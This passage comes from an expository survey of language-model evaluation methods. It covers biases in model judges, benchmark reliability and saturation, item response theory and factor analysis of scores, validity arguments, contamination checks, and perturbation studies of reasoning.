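- With a written rubric, the judge checks the answer against a list of requirements, and the score is the number it meets.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 by comparing GPT-4's choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Many researchers took these results as justification for replacing human judges with a model. But the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model that often failed to answer the question at all. When two models were close in quality, as they usually are when developers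 need a judge, agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to about 70%, compared with 50% by chance.

The same paper measured several biases. When the researchers showed each judge two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 24%. The judges mostly favored whichever answer came first. Evaluators can ask twice, with the order reversed, and count inconsistent verdicts as ties. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), whose judges include current models, still found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger than the median improvement in win rate, about 7 points, among the published comparisons Anand collected. Arena reported in May 2026 that human voters also showed a position bias, favoring the answer on the left in one kind of session. It now corrects for this.

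To test for a bias toward length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length by statistically estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. The correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected scores predict votes better, but voters like long answers too, so agreement with Arena can't prove that the bias is gone.

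Model judges may also favor their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the early Claude model about 25% higher, though Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish a bias. Their doubt was reasonable, since a judge could favor any model with similar preferences. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the same tendency in newer judges that also read images, along with biases related to an answer's position and, more strongly, its length.

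A preference for style over accuracy is more worrying, because people often use judges to catch errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

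Arena itself now uses a model in place of voters to produce its AutoEval scores, which it introduced in July 2026 to rate new models before people have voted on them. The new model answers real prompts, and the model standing in for voters compares those answers with existing ones. If it matches voters perfectly, it will reproduce their preference for long, cheerful answers as well as their better judgments.

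### Consistent judges that measure the wrong thing

Evaluators often check a judge by measuring its consistency, since that requires no correct grades. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that such a check may reveal little. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Zhu chose which points each answer contained, so the correct grade was known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each point was present, and 180 of the answers received usable grades.

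Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that is higher when answers that contain one point on a checklist tend to contain the others. It was 0.5223 for the judge's grades and 0.5231 for error-free grades, so 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability. The near match was partly luck, but the same problem appeared in simulations. The coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68 when Zhu changed only how much the answers varied in quality and kept the judge's error rate fixed.

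Comparing the grades with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of points, nearly always because it was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. A company using this judge to decide which answers are good enough would therefore accept too many, however often it repeated the test.

More questions don't fix a judge's particular tastes either. Anand analyzed 350,000 judgments by nine LLM judges, separating real differences between systems from differences in how particular judges treat particular systems. If a single judge scores an unlimited number of questions, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 approaches

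$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance in scores that comes from the systems themselves, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that comes from judges favoring different systems. A judge that adds half a point to each of one system's answers because of their style will keep doing so however many questions are added. On MT-Bench questions scored from 0 to 5, the limit was 0.600 for the full set of judges and 0.798 for the six current ones, so a single judge could not reach the usual threshold of 0.8 with any number of questions. With the six current judges, the limits for the other three sets of questions were above that threshold. At the benchmarks' normal sizes, two systems had to differ by between 0.41 and 1.24 points for the difference to be distinguished from noise. The median improvement in the papers Anand examined was 0.28 points.

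Asking judges to choose between two answers, shown in both orders, raised the limit to 0.99. The judges then ranked the systems almost identically, so one judge was enough. This agreement is a good reason to prefer pairwise choices, but it doesn't show that the rankings are right. If the judges all prefer long answers, they will all rank the wordiest system first.

### Grading work beyond the judge's ability

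A judge may mistake a convincing wrong answer for a right one if it can't solve the problem, and may do so even if it can. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two weaker models' answers to ten math questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, though it often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. When GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers, then used its solution as a reference for grading, failures fell to 3.

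This remedy works when the judge can solve the problem but is misled by what it reads. If it can't solve the problem, its own reference answer will be wrong, and the correct answer has to come from elsewhere. Anand provides some further evidence that references help. On the same questions, replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for reliable results from 18 to 3. Because all three changed at once, the references may account for only part of the reduction.

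Experts' reference answers can also be wrong. The specialists in theoretical physics found errors in their own solutions because of GPT-6 Astra's answers. Some tasks, such as writing a new research plan, have no reference answer, and a plan may be good because it differs from what an expert would have written.

A rubric written by an expert can help with such work. A lawyer might require a memo on a lease to give the notice period, identify who pays for repairs and warn about a missing signature. The judge then needs to find three facts, which is easier than deciding whether the memo is good legal advice. Zhu's experiment suggests that a judge can do this kind of checking fairly well. With pass marks from four to seven points out of ten, the judge correctly passed or failed answers in 90 to 96% of cases. Grading each checklist line separately also made its errors easier to find. Five of the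 130 lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, and a team could rewrite those lines. But Zhu built the answers to fit the checklists and did not test whether a checklist makes a judge more accurate than an overall score does. Real answers may be good or bad in ways that the rubric's writer didn't foresee.

Whatever the method, evaluators can measure and publish the judge's errors on a sample that people have graded carefully. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work, since an overall agreement rate doesn't distinguish these errors. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) contains 45 questions for documenting a judge, drawn from existing research on good evaluation practice. They include how the evaluators selected their criteria, what the criteria miss and which prompts the evaluators tried. The questions also cover context,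 partly because a judge of medical summaries needs different priorities from a judge of book reviews, so a good result in one setting doesn't establish that the judge will work in the other.

Few papers come close to this standard. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, no more than about a fifth stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. A judge is also hardest to validate on work that even experts struggle to grade, which is where it would be most useful. Evaluators can measure a judge's error rate on easier problems with known answers, but applying that rate to harder problems means assuming that the judge is no less accurate on them.

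## Studies of many benchmarks at once

Several groups have reviewed dozens or hundreds of benchmarks to find out how often they have problems such as wrong answer keys or biased judges. Others have analyzed the scores of many models on many tests, which can help show whether tests with different names measure different abilities.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not introduce a benchmark for language models, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

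Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that researchers use the term, such as "harmlessness", in several ways or have no clear definition of it. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely accepted definition. Without such a definition, nobody can say which of two "reasoning" benchmarks is wrong when they rank models differently.

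Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks. Reusing items can bring in features that the new designers didn't choose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a math competition. It bans calculators, so its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on its problems wouldn't show that a model can solve the same problems with awkward numbers.

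Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers can often work out a rough standard error from the number of questions, but they can't make a paired comparison without results for each question. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence, however weak, that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The reviewers often disagreed. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the same answer about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general picture, especially on matters of judgment such as whether a definition is contested. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its figures describe academic practice.

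Some of the eight recommendations in the review take little effort to follow. For example, Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether models can produce a required answer format, and letting them retry, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. Of the benchmarks in the review, 21.1% required a particular format, which can be difficult in itself.

### Which benchmarks saturate

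Even a well-built benchmark can become saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how far this had gone on 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation.

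That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating the results. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%. Their method treats the test as if it had 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points and an index of 0.82. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points and an index of almost exactly zero. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the actual number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

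A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. The effect of age was modest, and the trend could be due to chance. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

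Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, perhaps because experts write harder questions. But the expert-made benchmarks were also newer on average, so the effects of expert involvement and age are hard to separate. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

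Keeping a benchmark's questions private might not delay saturation much, even if it stops models from training on them, because models can still get better at the subject. A test that saturates for that reason has served its purpose. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation is a problem only when scores bunch together for some other reason, such as a test too small or too narrow to reveal the remaining differences.

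### A list of weaknesses from 2023

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*, organized earlier research around three questions: what to evaluate (areas such as reasoning, medicine and ethics), where to evaluate it (the choice of benchmark, of which the survey listed 46) and how to evaluate it (scoring by a program or by people). The survey also includes an early example of why the setup needs checking, in which researchers reported that GPT-4 did very well on MIT exams in math and engineering, but they had accidentally put the correct answers in the prompts.

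The survey's list of model weaknesses is now mostly out of date. It said models lacked current information, which search tools have largely solved for products that include them. It also said models tended to make mistakes in complex contexts, but this is no longer true of the best agents in general, as their results on TheoPhysEval show. Performance in languages with non-Latin scripts and little training text has probably improved a great deal too. Claude Mythos Preview's high score on multilingual MMLU supports this, though a high average can hide poor performance in some languages, and most of the world's languages have no such test.

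Two other warnings on Chang and colleagues' list have remained true for longer. The first was that models invent facts, and the 2025 evaluation of legal research tools found that they still did. The second was that models are sensitive to how a prompt is written. Current models used as judges still favor the answer presented first, so at least one form of that sensitivity remains.

### Putting different tests on one scale

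Comparing models across years is difficult because they rarely take the same tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the gaps in a typical table of scores: developers no longer run early benchmarks such as HellaSwag on new models, and newer ones such as GPQA did not exist when the early models came out. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can often fill these gaps. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together:

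$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success, and a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance. Raising the discrimination to 3 changes the chances to 95% and 50%, so the question separates the two models much better. On a question with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, the chances are 27% and 12%. For multiple-choice questions, Kearns uses a version that adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing. With four options, the stronger model's 27% chance becomes $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.27$, or about 45%.

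The same formula can describe whole benchmarks, with the score in place of the chance of success. Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with a discrimination of 1:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested |
| Model B | not tested | 50% |
| Model C | 50% | 12% |

If Test 1 has a difficulty of 0, A's ability is 1 and C's is 0. C scored 12% on Test 2, so Test 2 has a difficulty of 2. B scored 50% on it, so B's ability is also 2. B is therefore more capable than A, even though B's score was lower and the two never took the same test. This conclusion depends entirely on C, the only model that took both tests. If C did badly on Test 2 because of a formatting problem, the calculation overestimates both the test's difficulty and B's ability.

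*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, uses this approach to combine many benchmarks. Models' estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation used no dates or amounts of computing. The method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on tests of coding, math, agents, knowledge and writing. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

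As with Arena's ratings, the zero on this scale is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether a trend looks straight on the chart also depends on the formula. With a discrimination of 1, each extra point of ability $\theta$ multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. The index is still useful for seeing whether progress has sped up or which of two models is better overall. For choosing a model for one kind of work, scores for that work are more useful, since two models with the same index can have very different strengths.

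### How much one factor explains

A single index makes most sense if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Factor analysis tests this by looking for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations between scores. With one factor, a model's score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \ell_i f + e_i$$

where $f$ is the model's value on the factor, $\ell_i$ is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on the factor, and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test, including error. If scores and the factor are on a standard scale, the square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have 81% and 64% of their variance explained, and a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

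One factor usually explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Kearns cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component, a similar summary of the scores, accounted for 79.4% among frontier models.

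This is a problem for benchmarks that are supposed to measure something specific. Kearns explains that two math tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a geography test. If every test correlates about equally with every other, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability, though models may still have one. Developers tend to improve data, size and training methods together, so math and geography scores could rise together even if the model solves the two kinds of problem in completely different ways. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age.

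Kearns suspected that size affects language models' test scores much as age affects people's. Kearns's thesis analyzes 4,395 open models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared and was moderately related to size. Kearns then built a statistical model, called "structured capabilities", in which size influences a set of abilities, the abilities influence scores, and each task has its own measurement error. An S-shaped curve relates ability to score, as in item response theory.

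In this statistical model, the dominant factor split into three large ones, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14% of the shared variance. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, and the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm. The third was strongest on keeping track of objects as people swap them, a task that mostly the largest models could do. Kearns concludes that model size creates the illusion of a general factor.

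The thesis's own results make that conclusion doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve rather than the inclusion of size seems to have broken up the factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the number of parameters doesn't explain most of what the tasks have in common. *One Capability or Many?* transformed its scores in a similar way, and the general factor's share of the variance went up. Part of the difference may come from factor analysis itself, which can often describe the same correlations equally well with one broad factor or with several correlated ones.

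Prediction is a more practical test. Kearns left out each task in turn and used the abilities estimated from the other 18 to predict the top fifth of scores on it. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method based on principal components and 3.561 for the number of parameters alone. The structured model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was well within what chance could produce, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods clearly predicted better than the number of parameters alone, which is good evidence that scores on other tests add useful information.

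### Rankings and measurements

Benchmark scores might rank models correctly even if they are hard to interpret as amounts of an ability. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues this in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book of the same title (2025). In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend keeping test data hidden, but researchers put theirs online and competed on the same questions for years. The field made enormous progress even though this practice should have ruined the results.

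Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the dominant benchmark of the 2010s for recognizing objects in photographs. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images meant to be as different from ImageNet as possible, and trained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The accuracies changed, but the models ranked in the same order.

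Some evidence from language models supports this. Translated MMLU ranked models in nearly the same order as some local tests of school subjects. But the ImageNot researchers controlled what each model trained on. Language models train on different and often secret data, so one may have been trained much more than another for a particular test. Companies also have good reason to train models for the tests. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks for frontier models.

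Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's can easily change a model's ranking. A model trained on Arena data, as in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, could pass a rival on ArenaHard while remaining worse at nearly everything else. Hardt proposes training every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. If one model leads only because it has already trained on similar tasks, its lead should shrink or disappear. This is a good way to compare the underlying models, but outsiders often can't retrain a company's best model. It also doesn't measure how the model performs as sold, which is what matters to a buyer.

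Combining several tasks into one ranking can also let weak models change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to B on a third. If a model gets one point for each rival it beats on each task, A leads by 2 to 1. Now add two weaker models, C and D, which lose to B on every task. A beats both on the first two tasks but loses to both on the third. A now has 6 points and B has 7, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores instead would prevent this reversal, but then a task with widely spread scores could decide the ranking by itself. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular multi-task benchmarks, and concludes that the stability of the ImageNet period does not extend to these benchmarks.

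Hardt's case is therefore strongest when models have had similar preparation and the ranking covers one task. Even then, the ranking, like an Arena rating, can't show whether the best model is good enough to use.

### From a score to a claim

Specialists in educational testing faced a similar problem with exams. Samuel Messick argued that validity concerns the conclusions and actions people base on a score, including their consequences, a view close to the one in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. He described two threats to validity, which are that a test may leave out part of the ability or may measure something else. Michael Kane turned this view into a procedure in which the person using a score writes out each step from the score to the claim, then looks for evidence for and against each step. Kane's main steps are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

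Suppose an agent resolves 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a manager concludes that the agent can handle most of a team's bug fixes and that the team can therefore be smaller.

1. **Scoring** goes from the agent's patches to the 80%. It assumes that a patch passes the tests if and only if it fixes the issue. Later checks of the tests found failures in both directions.
2. **Generalization** goes from these tasks to others of the same kind. If the tasks were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. In fact they come from only 12 open-source Python projects, and some of the fixes had leaked into training data.
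3. **Extrapolation** goes from tasks of this kind to the team's actual work. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. At that rate, an agent that passes 80% of the tasks would produce acceptable patches for about 40%. METR studied older agents, so the share may be higher now, but the team's code may also be in another language or have far fewer tests.
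4. **Decision** goes from the agent's ability to the smaller team. It depends on matters the benchmark doesn't cover, such as how long people take to review the patches and how much damage a bad one could do.

The third step of the argument fails even if the first two are fixed. Better tests and a thousand more tasks from the same projects would make the 80% more accurate, but they wouldn't show whether this team would accept the patches. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) criticize the same kind of leap in claims about general ability. They compare benchmarks said to measure general ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to display everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

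A more modest claim needs less support. Suppose a manager wants to know only whether a new agent is better than last year's at fixing issues in well-tested Python projects. Flawed tests affect both agents, so they distort the comparison less than either agent's score. But the newer agent could still score higher because it trained on more of the leaked fixes. The manager could check by running both agents on issues that the projects resolved after the newer model's training data ends.

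## Experiments that alter the test

A manager who tests an agent on issues newer than its training data is running a small experiment. Researchers have altered many tests in similar ways to find out what models' scores depend on.

Some of these experiments change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the person in a word problem. If the score falls, the model was relying on that detail. Others remove something that the task requires. In the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies, the number of cookies each person gets depends on how many batches Beth baked. If the experimenter deletes the number of batches and the model still gives the original answer, 6, it probably remembers the problem. The main difficulty is changing only one thing. New numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, and then a lower score is only weak evidence that the model had memorized the original problems.

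### Shortcuts in early models

In 2019 the model BERT scored 77% in its best run on a test of reasoning about arguments, within three points of untrained people. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions, only one of which connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found BERT's score surprising because the task seems to require knowledge about the world that BERT had no obvious way to get.

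In one test, a model is given a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and must choose the correct assumption. BERT still reached 71% when trained on the pairs of assumptions alone, without the claim or reason. Certain words, above all "not", were associated with the correct answer. In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Choosing the assumption with "not" in these items and guessing on the rest would score about 57%, and BERT could combine this rule with other cues.

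Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the assumption that all other search engines redirect to it becomes the right answer. With these copies added, every word appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its median to 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for a BERT trained on this set's 1,210 examples, though the result doesn't show what the same network could learn from better examples.

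In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed that a model might judge whether one sentence implies another by checking whether the second uses only words from the first. In the usual training data, most second sentences of this kind were implied by the first (2,158 examples, against 261 that were not). They therefore wrote pairs that break the pattern, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

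BERT scored 84% on the standard test. On three groups of sentences that broke the pattern, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would score 50%. Scores so far below chance are more informative than a score of 50%, because they show that the model was consistently following a wrong rule. People recruited online got 76% of a sample right, with mistakes about equally common in both directions, and linguists got 97%. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, BERT did very well on the new test. The network was therefore able to learn the distinction, but little in its original training data had required it.

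These particular shortcuts date from when developers trained a model on each task before testing it. Current models get much broader training, but removing part of the question is still useful, as in the experiments that gave models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions.

### Looking for contamination

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write new questions that are as similar as possible to the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and initially kept the set, called GSM1k, private.

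The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also asked 19 people to pick out the one new problem from groups of five, and the people were right 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

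Even so, some models did up to 8% worse on it. Models from the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Their developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully. Alternatively, a strong model may be able to solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

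A drop of 8% could easily change a model's position on a leaderboard, but it matters much less to the claim that a model can solve grade-school problems. Phi-2, one of the models with a clear drop, still solved more than half of the new problems.

Evaluators can also look for memorization by measuring the probability a model gives to the text of a test, because models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Zhang and colleagues did this with the GSM8K test problems. Models that gave these problems higher probabilities tended to have larger drops on GSM1k ($r^2 = 0.36$, based on ranks). This suggests that some models had partly memorized the test, but the relationship is loose, and a model may also give a problem a high probability because it has trained on thousands of similar ones. Verbatim recall is stronger evidence. OpenAI, for example, found that models could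 reproduce the original patches for some SWE-bench tasks, though a model that can't reproduce an answer may still have benefited from training on it.

An easier method is to use questions that someone else wrote after the model's training data ended. The AIME math competition publishes new problems every year. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although people had done better. The human scores make it less likely that the newer problems were harder, so it is reasonable to suspect contamination. However, each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

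*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites benchmarks such as LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources. These benchmarks need regular updates because the next generation of models may train on the current questions.

### Changing names, numbers and clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that change the answer. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In the hardest version, the price also drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the total is $18.

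A last set of problems includes a clause that should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
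|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues think these results support the hypothesis that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The evidence for this varies a lot between columns.

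Changing only the names and numbers is the purest test, since the reasoning stays the same, but it also produces the smallest drop. GPT-4o-mini's fall from 95% to 91.7% could be chance, because a score of 95% on 100 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points. Most of the 25 models scored higher on the originals than on the variants, but these results aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to have slightly easier numbers than the variants, every model will appear to drop. The variants do have somewhat more three-digit answers. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions Ivanova and colleagues made in a critique, but they defend their own test.

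Adding two clauses makes a problem harder for anyone, so those drops don't show that a model was relying on memory. But Phi-3-mini lost more than half of its score, while o1-preview lost almost none of its own, so a score of 85% on the original problems was a poor predictor of performance on slightly longer ones.

The irrelevant clause had the largest effect, even on the best models. Showing the models eight solved examples of the same problem, without the extra clause, did not fix the errors for most of them. Subtracting the small kiwis is an understandable mistake, since school problems seldom include a number for no reason, and a reader could take the remark as a hint that small kiwis don't count. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect new names to confuse a grade-school student with real understanding, but they offer no results from students on any version of the test.

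Newer models seem much less affected by such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways and at several strengths. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when distracting context was added, and changes in wording and format had little effect on stronger models. Some of this improvement may be because the templates have been public since 2024 and could be in newer models' training data.

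### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A bigger change keeps the reasoning the same but alters a convention behind it. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten, it is 100. The procedure is the same, but a model that has mostly memorized sums will get the answer wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 pairs of tasks this way. The altered tasks included a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess games in which knights and bishops swap starting squares. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule.

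GPT-4 and the other models still solved some of the altered tasks, but did consistently worse than on the familiar versions. This puts them between a model that only recited answers, which would have failed almost completely on the altered tasks, and one with a fully general skill, which would have done almost as well as on the familiar ones. A person who has used base 10 since childhood and tries base 9 for the first time also falls in between.

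*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested more recent models on AIME problems altered in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Models with public weights did much worse, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on some problems with distorted text. All the models handled changes of meaning, such as substituted words, relatively well. This pattern is a reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that the weaker models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text, because those models may have been unable to read the distorted problems in the first place.

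Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, far more than the other two proprietary models. It seems unlikely that its mathematical reasoning was so much more fragile than theirs, since all three were among the strongest models of early 2026. Refusals or formatting failures could also produce an average like this, so the individual answers matter more.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that new reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, failed completely once a puzzle got big enough. Newspapers covered the result as a warning about the limits of AI. The researchers had chosen puzzles because they could increase the difficulty step by step without changing the rules, and because a program could check every move.

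The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which need 31 moves. The models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and their accuracy then fell to about zero, even when they were given the algorithm. Close to that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they were far from their length limit.

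Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three objections:

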